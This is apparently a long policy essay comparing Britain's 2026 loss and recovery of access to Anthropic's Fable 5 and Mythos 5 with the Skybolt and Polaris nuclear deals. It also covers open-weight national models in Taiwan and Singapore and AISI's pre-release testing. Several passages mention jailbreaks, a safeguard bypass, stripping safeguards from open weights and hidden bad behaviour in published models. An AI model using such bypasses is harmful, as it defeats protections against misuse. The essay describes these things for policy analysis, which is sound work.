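Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend lobbying the White House to restore British access, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption. This account of the refusal relies on one unnamed person, and The Next Web gives neither a confirmation nor a denial from Downing Street. It is still plausible, because Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) reported that the refusal extended to the whole G7. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* also reported that officials had indicated any relaxation would probably apply globally, and Fable's eventual return was global.

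The Next Web also reported that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work before it was abruptly disabled. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few of them could have come to depend on it. The larger concern was the effect of a longer ban. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the most capable models were now used in drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity.

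The European Union negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Trump, European leaders and the heads of the AI companies met at the G7 summit in France that week, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the order.

### How access came back

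American organisations got Mythos back first. On 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his department had assessed "diversion risks", the danger of the model reaching the wrong people. According to Chatham House, every organisation on the list was American. The British government's cyber defenders therefore still could not use Mythos 5, even though a British engineer at an approved American company could.

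On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, although it also blocked harmless programming work more often. The company promised the US government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two sides had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. None of Anthropic's published commitments gave foreign customers a right to be notified if their access were cut off again.

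### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick had used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal, but this was the first applied to people who merely use a model.

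*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds the order's legal basis uncertain. One regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied the order to citizens of every foreign country. He also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

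A more basic problem is whether a user of a hosted model receives an export at all. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable only sends questions and gets answers, and never sees the weights or the code. The Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can use hosted access to copy a model by distillation. The essay responds that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export under the regulations.

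This doubt would not help a state that wanted its own copy of a model. The essay accepts that giving someone access to the weights probably does release the technology. An American company that planned to give Britain the weights, as with Polaris, would have a weaker case against an export order than one selling hosted access. Britain would be better off only after delivery, when an order could no longer switch the model off.

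Members of Congress asked in a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), whether the department had followed the consultation process in the law on emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. The State Department therefore had no formal opportunity to object on behalf of allies.

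### Whether allies will get a weaker version

With Fable and Mythos, it is easy to sell different countries different levels of capability. A weaker export model needs only more classifiers around the same weights, whereas a weaker missile would need its own design and production line. Access to the two versions changed several times in 2026.

| Period | Fable, for the public | Mythos, for selected American organisations | Mythos, for selected foreign organisations |
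|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Available worldwide | Available | Available to existing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| 26 to 30 June | Withdrawn | Available to an approved list | Withdrawn |
| From 1 July | Available worldwide | Available to an approved list | Anthropic in talks with the US government |
| September (version 5.1) | Available | Available to selected organisations | Not available |

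The last row comes partly from eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, which reports that only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. The export order had ended two months earlier, so a licence requirement for Mythos 5 cannot explain the restriction. Chatham House reports that governments at the G7 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for advanced AI, which would presumably leave some countries with less access.

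There is still little evidence of a deliberate policy. Anthropic itself created the two versions to keep hacking and biology skills from criminals, and most Americans also get only Fable. Its first Mythos release in April also favoured American organisations, and the company later extended access to European ones, so the September restriction could have been another first stage. But the US government now clearly takes part in deciding who moves up from Fable to Mythos.

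Article VI of the Polaris Sales Agreement requires both navies' missiles to come off the same production lines. That rule would not help Britain much if applied literally to AI. Fable and Mythos share one set of weights, so a supplier could comply while sending Britain the version that passes every question about hacking to an older model. That happens in few sessions overall, but a cyber-defence agency would run into it constantly. An equal-standards promise for AI would have to cover the safeguards and the list of approved users as well as the weights.

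A recipient state that built its own safety layer would avoid Anthropic's classifiers, but it would have to convince Washington that its own safeguards were as good. The June order followed the discovery of a small gap in what Anthropic called the strongest safeguards it had ever applied to a model. An American official who reacted that strongly to this gap would be unlikely to ignore a flaw in British safeguards.

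### Compared with the cancellation of Skybolt

When Washington cancelled Skybolt in 1962, the RAF lost a missile it was still waiting for but kept its existing bombers and bombs. In June 2026, users lost a working product within hours, but the damage was much smaller. They went back to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, whereas the end of Skybolt had threatened the future of Britain's main deterrent.

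Kennedy offered Polaris as a replacement before the end of 1962. In 2026 Washington offered Britain no substitute, and British users regained Fable only when everyone else did. If the ban had continued, Britain could not simply have switched to OpenAI's newest model, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, at the American government's request.

Macmillan had a stronger bargaining position at Nassau than Starmer did, because he could point to an American promise and to British warheads. Starmer had no comparable promise. British customers had contracts with Anthropic, but Mishcon de Reya notes that most agreements of this kind let the supplier suspend service to comply with regulations. Britain's best contribution was AISI's work on Fable's safeguards, which was useful to Anthropic and Washington but apparently earned Britain no special treatment.

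The other large difference was that a private company, Anthropic, owned Fable. The American government funded Skybolt and could end the programme by stopping the money. Anthropic had customers around the world and wanted to keep them, so Britain had an ally inside the United States. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, at firms including Nvidia and Adobe, also signed an open letter calling for an end to the restrictions.

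Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so American customers lost Fable too. This probably helped foreign users, because it gave Americans their own reasons to complain. Greenberg Traurig has since advised companies to consider how they would check the nationality of people using AI. If suppliers and their customers learn to do this well, a future order could cut off foreigners alone, and fewer Americans would have reason to oppose it.

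### A quarrel with one firm, or a power to license

The episode was arguably mostly about Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. During the ban Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that his department had kicked Anthropic out "forever" and that each day proved the decision right. RUSI sees the company as a public example of what the government could do. After the G7 summit Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a threat to national security, and the order ended within two weeks.

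Washington also has a commercial reason not to issue such an order again. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, points out that the administration has a programme to promote exports of American AI. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led European governments to look for other suppliers, and expects the Anthropic order to have a similar effect.

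This account does not easily explain the treatment of OpenAI, which had no such feud with the government but still held back the general release of GPT-5.6 when officials asked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 27 June that the company objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default". Axios later reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July. That month CNBC's sources said the administration was deciding which companies could use the latest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied giving approvals, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

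*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the result is in effect a licensing system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress makes the same argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The executive order of 2 June set up voluntary testing before release and expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. But after Anthropic lost its best product for 18 days, other companies may not feel free to decline a request.

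The second reading is stronger, mainly because of GPT-5.6. But "licensing" makes the arrangement sound more settled than it is. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria and challenge a refusal. The administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models in August and did not publish it. The legal theory behind the June order also remains doubtful. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew it a week later, which may have left a judge with little to decide.

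### The powers that remain

Supplying Fable 5 to British users no longer requires an export licence. The 30 June letter lifting the controls, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), covers exports, re-exports and access by foreigners in the United States. But Lutnick gave up none of the authority he had claimed. The Commerce Department can still send a private letter to any American AI company, naming any model, with immediate effect. A company that resisted would have to go to court while facing possible criminal penalties, and its foreign customers would probably lose the service in the meantime.

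The voluntary framework lets the government get the same result more quietly, because officials who see a model before its release can ask the company to limit who receives it. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September the White House extended this approach to Britain's testers, asking that American reviewers see new models before AISI did. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders still did not know about the framework in October, including whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Until Washington publishes the terms, an ally negotiating with an American company cannot know whether the company is allowed to deliver what it offers.

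## Open-weight models that states download and adapt

A state that does not want to depend on a supplier's consent, or on Washington's, can use weights that a company has already published. Taiwan and Singapore have both built national models this way without having to negotiate a supply agreement first.

### Taiwan's TAIDE

Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council began the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE) in April 2023. One aim, according to Chavez, was to offer an alternative to Chinese chatbots, which by law must follow "core socialist" values. The council did not intend TAIDE to replace ChatGPT. Taiwan Panorama's *TAIDE* (2026) lists the engine's main functions as translating between Chinese and English, writing emails and articles, and summarising text.

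The team started with Meta's Llama 2 and moved in 2024 to the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. It trained this model on another 43 billion tokens in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. *Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1-GGUF*, a copy of the model's documentation on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the sources, which include eleven years of civil court records, thirty years of news agency reports, parliamentary records, dictionaries and 20 books of fairy tales.

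The training took 2,336 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, or about a day on 100 chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, that would cost about $7,000. Chip time for one training run was therefore a tiny part of the whole project's cost, which Chavez puts at $7.4 million and the Taipei Times (2023) reported as between $65 million and $98 million.

TAIDE's developers wrote their own test of 500 questions covering the five tasks. The smallest Llama 2 averaged 4.4, and the TAIDE model built on it averaged 8.3. The largest Llama 2, with ten times as many weights, averaged only 5.2, so local training helped much more than size did. The score for writing articles rose from 2.6 to 9.6, but the score for translating Chinese into English rose only from 6.1 to 7.2, evidently because Llama 2 could already read Chinese much better than it could write it. The documentation gives no score for unmodified Llama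 3, but the science council told the Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates other agencies, that TAIDE was far more accurate than the Llama 3 model of the same size.

According to TAIDE's *Key Research and Development Activities Timeline*, the team finished training and basic testing within four days of Llama 3's release, but the next update took about ten months. Radio Taiwan International's *Taiwan's version of ChatGPT "TAIDE" downloaded over 170,000 times* (2025) reports that Yao Chin-min, an official at the computing centre behind the project, said Taiwan could not follow every new version of Llama and had to consider carefully when to retrain. Staffing was probably part of the problem, because the Control Yuan found that the project had gone from six full-time engineers to two.

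Local data was also hard to get. The team had to approach agencies one by one and obtained 58 public-sector datasets, only two of which were complete on the government's open-data site. The public news agency charged for its articles, while a private news site provided its own for free. The government has since built a shared collection. More than 200 agencies had contributed over 1 billion tokens to it by January 2026, according to a notice from the university STUST, *【轉知】數位發展部「臺灣主權 AI 訓練語料庫」申請事宜* (2026). That is about a fortieth of the Chinese text used to train the 2024 model.

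In August 2025 TAIDE moved from Llama to Google's Gemma 3, and updated that version in February 2026. Universities have used TAIDE to build an agricultural search system and a robot that converses in Taiwanese. Of 60 companies that used a government computing platform in 2024, 22 fine-tuned TAIDE. But the Control Yuan also lists organisations, including the education ministry, the chipmaker TSMC and a military hospital, that adopted leading commercial AI services. Customers did not need their own hardware to use those services. Hugging Face's *TAIDE* shows about 1,000 recent downloads for the newest version, slightly fewer than for the Llama version it replaced. If Taiwan's offices mostly use foreign hosted models, a national copy will not prevent much of the disruption from a cut-off.

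### Singapore's SEA-LION

Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from nothing, then switched to adapting other people's. It has changed supplier more often than Taiwan has.

| Year | Base of TAIDE | Base of SEA-LION |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Llama 2 (Meta) | None |
| 2024 | Llama 2 and Llama 3 (Meta) | Llama 3 (Meta) and Gemma 2 (Google) |
| 2025 | Llama 3.1 (Meta), then Gemma 3 (Google) | Gemma 3 (Google) and Qwen3 (Alibaba) |
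| 2026 | Gemma 3 (Google) | Nemotron 3 (Nvidia) |

The move to Qwen attracted attention because Alibaba is Chinese. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) presented it as a change of sides, but Singapore was also working with American suppliers. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes how Google helped build another version of the same SEA-LION generation on Gemma 3.

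*OpenSeal* (2026) reports that Singapore added about 500 billion tokens in 11 languages to Gemma's training data and 100 billion in seven languages to Qwen's. Alibaba had already trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, so Singapore contributed less than 0.3 per cent of the model's total training data.

*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), the technical report on the Nemotron versions, describes the work in full. The team trained the larger version, which has 120 billion weights, on 33.5 billion more tokens, using 32 Nvidia H200 chips for just under eight days. The team then used about 112 chips for a day on a form of distillation. The version being trained generated answers, a much larger Nvidia model scored them token by token, and the training program adjusted the weights towards what the Nvidia model would have produced. Google's terms forbid customers to distil Gemini in this way. At $3 an hour for each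 chip, the two stages would cost about $26,000.

AI Singapore, the national programme that develops SEA-LION, compared the result with Nvidia's original on SEA-HELM, its own test of Southeast Asian languages.

| Language | Nvidia's original | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 |
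| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Overall | 49.3 | 63.4 |

The gains were largest in the languages where the original model was weakest, so a government serving Tamil speakers would get a much more useful model, but adaptation would make little difference to one serving Indonesian speakers. Adaptation can also make a model worse at some tasks. The smaller model, with 30 billion weights, improved overall from 46.9 to 51.6, but its score for following instructions in Indonesian fell from 88 to 80.

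The model's performance in Burmese and Tamil might have improved further with a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before a model reads it. Nvidia's tokenizer cuts Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did, so the model learns less from each one. Singapore kept Nvidia's tokenizer because replacing it would have meant changing parts of the model that Nvidia had already trained. Taiwan, by contrast, had added 24,720 Chinese characters and common words to Llama 2's vocabulary, according to Li's *TAIDE*.

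SEA-LION is a small national project by budget. Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, gave the budget as S$70 million, shared with a second national model, MERaLiON. Chavez's figure of $52 million for SEA-LION alone appears to be the same sum in US dollars.

People had downloaded SEA-LION about 235,000 times by May 2025, according to Malay Mail (2025). The Indonesian technology group GoTo was an early user, and its chief data officer said training a model from scratch was "often prohibitively expensive". MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry, told parliament in February 2026 that the Monetary Authority of Singapore had also used the national models. UN Women told Computer Weekly about a planned service that would let migrant workers file complaints in their own language. None of these sources reports how many people use the model each day.

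In GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, Mark Pereira describes SEA-LION as handling the layer where language and culture matter most, possibly within a larger system of several models. Its developers do not expect it to do everything, and Singapore would then still need foreign models for the rest.

### A copy that nobody can recall

A state that downloads published weights has more freedom than Britain has with Trident. It can keep the file indefinitely without sending it back for servicing, and it can change the model however it likes. If the licence allows, it can also give the adapted model away, as Taiwan and Singapore do. An American order like the one against Anthropic could not have removed Llama from a computer in Taipei. For this reason, Chavez describes open models as a way to soften the effect of losing access to foreign models.

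Having a copy of a model also lets a state examine it when it distrusts the supplier. Taiwan's Control Yuan received a complaint that the weather service and an air force weather unit were using Pangu, a forecasting model from the Chinese company Huawei. The weather service replied that it ran the published software on an internal network for research, without any connection to Huawei. Neither organisation used the model in its normal forecasting, and the Control Yuan did not find enough evidence to fault them. If the model had been hosted in China, the weather service would have had to send its requests there.

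### What a publisher does not promise

Article IV of the Polaris Sales Agreement gave Britain access to later developments of the missile, but the publisher of an open-weight model has no such obligation to its users. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 tops the SEA-HELM leaderboard* (November 2025) celebrated the company's work with Singapore. A year later Alibaba launched a new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing its weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). Singapore could keep its adapted Qwen3 but had no right to Qwen4-Max.

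Technical support is equally uncertain. Google and Alibaba have helped Singapore, presumably because a national project is good publicity, but either company could stop helping. A ministry that finds a fault in a published model may have to fix it without the developer's help.

Some faults may be impossible to find. A publisher could train a model, deliberately or by accident, to behave badly in rare circumstances. Engineers can read every number in the file and still be unable to predict how the model will behave in every situation, so no inspection of the weights is comparable to checking a missile against a specification. Running the model on an isolated network, as the weather service did, stops information from leaking out but does not make the answers correct.

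Users can also remove the safeguards in published weights. This is useful to a state that wants its own safety layer, but criminals can do it too.

### How far behind the free models are

The most capable open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index. The gap in ability was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in hacking.

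The lag may be longer for work that developers have not prepared for. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, deliberately or not. A government's own tasks are more like the private tests, so the longer estimate is probably more useful to an official choosing a model.

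Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, ranked first among them on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. This is awkward for Taiwan, which began TAIDE partly to counter Chinese chatbots and has built it only on American base models.

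National models are further behind than these measurements suggest, because states have adapted small models. TAIDE's newest version has 12 billion weights, and the Qwen version of SEA-LION can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. Tan said that SEA-LION "is not a frontier model". A state could download and adapt Kimi, but it would need more chips and engineers than Taiwan has given TAIDE.

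### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Chinese supply

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The weights became public on 4 November.

This omission resembles the American decision to sell Polaris "less warheads", but it removed much less of the danger. Kimi's predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the new model kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Most of its hacking ability probably came from general improvements in programming and long tasks, which Moonshot could not remove without spoiling the product. An omission is still harder to undo than a refusal, because a user has to supply the missing knowledge. But Moonshot made the choice for everyone, including states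 that wanted to use the model to defend their own networks.

The Chinese government may also limit what such companies publish. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

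Under these rules, a state can keep a Chinese model it has already downloaded, but future models would still need a simplified licence, which Beijing could refuse. A country that adopted Chinese open-weight models to avoid depending on Washington would be safe from a sudden cut-off by either government, but it would depend on Moonshot's commercial plans and Beijing's approval for new versions.

### Bargaining over the remaining gap

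Kennedy's offer of Polaris at Nassau would have been worth much less if Macmillan could have got a slightly older missile for free. A supplier of frontier AI is in that weaker position because any state can already download a model some months old for free. The supplier can offer only its newest model's advantage over that one, along with support and a promise of future versions.

The difference is worth more for some tasks than others. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, argues that costs fall sharply once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. So privileged supply is worth little for letters and translations. A ministry would pay for it to do tasks that no free model can do yet, and would have to keep paying as those tasks changed.

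For the same reason, it becomes harder to get a state to promise not to develop frontier AI. The state gains less by making the promise and would lose less by breaking it. The promise would also be difficult to define. If Taiwan made it, for example, it would be unclear whether training Kimi on another 500 billion tokens was a violation. Forbidding such training would also threaten ordinary language projects like SEA-LION, while allowing it would let a state approach the frontier from a base model that others had paid for.

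On the other hand, diffusion might make such promises less necessary. In *Geopolitical Considerations* (2024), the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, argued that foreign states able to use open American models might not want to spend the time and money to build their own. The agency also expected open models to strengthen alliances, although it warned that they would help hostile states get around American chip controls. GoTo's choice fits the argument about cost, as does Singapore's decision to stop training models from scratch. But a state that abstains because building is expensive can change its mind. In April 2026, Chuang reported in *NSTC forms task force to lead Taiwan's multimodal AI foundation model development* that Taiwan's science council had set up a group to develop a foundation model, a general model of the kind it had previously taken from others.

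Security is the best argument that the remaining gap between open-weight and frontier models could still matter a great deal. At the pace of releases in 2026, even a few months' lag leaves a country's network defenders well behind the best-equipped attackers. Free models make this worse, because even poorly funded attackers now start with capabilities that were new a few months earlier. On this view, the spread of free models makes early access to the frontier more valuable to a cyber-defence agency, even as it becomes less valuable to everyone else.

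The argument holds for contests between well-equipped states, but an old model can do serious damage even when it is no better than the defender's. Developers of open-source software often publish a security fix in their code before users receive the update. An attacker can study the fix, work out the flaw and exploit it in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, did this in October 2026 for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. A government with the newest American model would still have been exposed until its computers installed the update.

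Access to frontier models would help that government find such flaws earlier, but the government would also need to install updates faster, which no supplier can do for it. Privileged supply is therefore most valuable to a fairly small group of cyber defenders, intelligence officers and military planners. To get early access for this group, a government might accept strict conditions on how its members use a model, but it would have much less reason to promise that none of its companies or universities would build a frontier model.

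## What Britain builds and tests for itself

A country that wants early access to American frontier models needs to give Washington and the companies a reason to grant it. Under the nuclear agreements, Britain's own warhead work was part of that reason. For AI, Britain has two possible equivalents. AISI already tests frontier models for their developers, and a British start-up called Cosine is planning a national model.

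### What AISI does with an unreleased model

Britain set up AISI in 2023 as a research body inside its science and technology ministry. Developers can give AISI's staff access to a new model before its release. The staff measure what the model can do, for example in hacking, and look for ways around its safeguards.

AISI has, for example, tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra could break into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. The network had been through a security review, and each model had to attack it without help, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the 11 it completed, before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The quickest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours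 and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might therefore be harder to break into. If all the models had the same head start, the error matters less for the comparison with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time.

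Such tests let AISI warn developers about gaps in their safeguards before criminals find them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 is one example. Developers can also point to an outside body's results when customers doubt their own. AISI also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which evaluators use in several countries, including the United States.

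The Zero Energy tests needed OpenAI's cooperation, because AISI ran them with the models' cyber safeguards off. If a developer stopped cooperating, AISI could still test the public version of a model after its release, but it would learn much less about the abilities that the safeguards block. AISI can download open-weight models without anyone's permission. It has tested two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and reports that they trailed closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

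### Who stopped the tests, and when

AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so it relies on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026 it lost early access to at least one important model, and accounts differ on whether Anthropic or the White House was responsible.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI for testing first |
| By 9 September | The Financial Times reports the omission |
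| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US officials have tested them |
| 25 September | A British official confirms Politico's report to Bloomberg |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed the decision |
| 10 to 13 November | AISI tests a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra |

The first reports treated the decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI as Anthropic's. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote that the company had declined to submit the model to AISI while giving access to similar American organisations. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote instead that a White House order in September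 had prompted Anthropic to restrict the model.

Butcher's dates cannot be quite right, because any testing before a release on 1 September would have taken place in August, and an order given in September would have come too late to prevent it. But the policy may well predate September. A senior American official told Politico that reviewing models at home first "has been our policy with every new frontier model", and Stan relays Politico's view that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request. Over the summer, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that the American government was approving the partner list for Project Glasswing, whose members were the only organisations to get Mythos 5.1. *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) reports that British officials suspected American involvement before Politico's story appeared.

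Most likely, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in line with an American policy that was already in place, and the public learned of the policy three weeks later. This is an inference, since only Butcher dates the White House's instruction, and his date is too late to explain what happened to Mythos 5.1. "Order" is probably too strong a word. Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), describes a request, although a company that remembered June might not have felt free to refuse.

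Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts a second refusal by Anthropic within a month, but the other accounts name only Mythos 5.1, so this is probably the same refusal counted twice. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. By then, AISI had gone without Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days.

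The early evidence for the reversal was weak. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) was a Reuters story based on the Telegraph's report, and neither the White House nor the companies had responded to Reuters. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November is better evidence that early access had resumed, at least for OpenAI's models.

### Whether good testing earns access

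American nuclear help shrank when Britain stopped testing warheads in the 1960s and grew again when the tests resumed. AISI's access did not follow that pattern in 2026. Nothing suggests that its work got worse before the September change or better before the October reversal. According to Butcher, the Telegraph credited the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Dacombe describes AISI's earlier access as "a system of patronage" that depended on the companies and, officials now suspected, on the US government.

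The events of that autumn fit this description better than the idea of access earned by expertise. Expertise probably still helped, since it was why companies had invited AISI to test their models, and it gave Narayan a basis for argument. But a company that values AISI's advice cannot share a model if its own government objects, and the US government has less need of British testers. By May 2026 it had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, as well as renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September some in Britain feared Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier models.

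The nuclear comparison can be pushed too far here, because the United States did not need British warhead scientists either, as the Ministry of Defence acknowledged in a 1987 memo. But Britain had negotiated two treaties while its work was in favour, and they still bound the Americans when it was not. AISI has voluntary arrangements with companies, which the White House was able to interrupt with a request. If Britain wants testing to play the role that warheads did, it should ask for a binding agreement while it has good access.

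Parliament could instead require companies to submit models to AISI before selling them in Britain. If an American request conflicted with that law, a company might release its models in Britain later. British users would then wait longer for them, and AISI would gain little.

Even guaranteed access for testing would give Britain much less than it gets under the Polaris agreement. AISI's staff can use a model for a few days and warn the government about what is coming. The warning helps the people who defend government networks, but testing access does not let them use the model themselves. Butcher reports that the government plans to use frontier AI to protect Whitehall departments from cyberattacks, and it needs a supply of models to do that.

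techUK's *The UK’s defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article for a British technology trade association, puts a higher value on testing. It argues that a state controls an AI system only if it can check independently how the system behaves, wherever the computers are. With more than 400 AI projects under way at the Ministry of Defence, somebody certainly has to do this checking, and the article complains that Britain's testers are scattered and short of money. But knowing how a model behaves does not keep it running. AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the June order, and British users lost the model anyway.

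Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a different use for AISI's skills, which is to work with ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, on verifying claims about AI systems and the firms that build them. They think AISI could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither the United States nor China. This could matter a good deal to a bargain in which states agree not to build frontier AI, since each would want to know that the others were keeping their word. An American inspector would be a poor choice if American companies were also the suppliers. Britain might be more acceptable, though less so if it received privileged supply itself.

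### Lumen Sovereign and the computer in Bristol

Cosine announced its national model, Lumen Sovereign, in June 2026. The Next Web lists 11 organisations that have signed non-binding agreements to help shape it, including the banks HSBC, Lloyds and NatWest, the telecoms company BT, and the defence firms BAE Systems and Babcock. Cosine was founded in 2022 and had raised just $8 million from investors.

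Cosine plans to train the model from scratch, using its own datasets on more than 30 kinds of regulated work, such as checks for money laundering. It already makes coding models that handle COBOL, Fortran and Ada. Much of Britain's banking and defence software is still written in these old languages, which most AI tools handle badly.

Public money makes the plan possible. In April the government's Sovereign AI programme, worth up to £500 million, chose Cosine for its first group of companies and gave it time on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. In June Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced about £400 million for specialist AI chips. The model did not yet exist when Cosine made its announcement, but the company aimed to have it in use by the end of 2026, which The Next Web called "a formidable task".

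Developers of current frontier models rarely publish what they spend on training, so this comparison uses an older model. Meta reported using about 31 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. At $3 per chip-hour, that is about $93 million, more than eleven times what Cosine had raised. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the same generation. Cosine would need the whole machine for nearly eight months to repeat Meta's training run, but Isambard-AI is a national research computer that many other teams use. The result would be roughly a 2024 model, although better training methods since then would get more out of the same computing.

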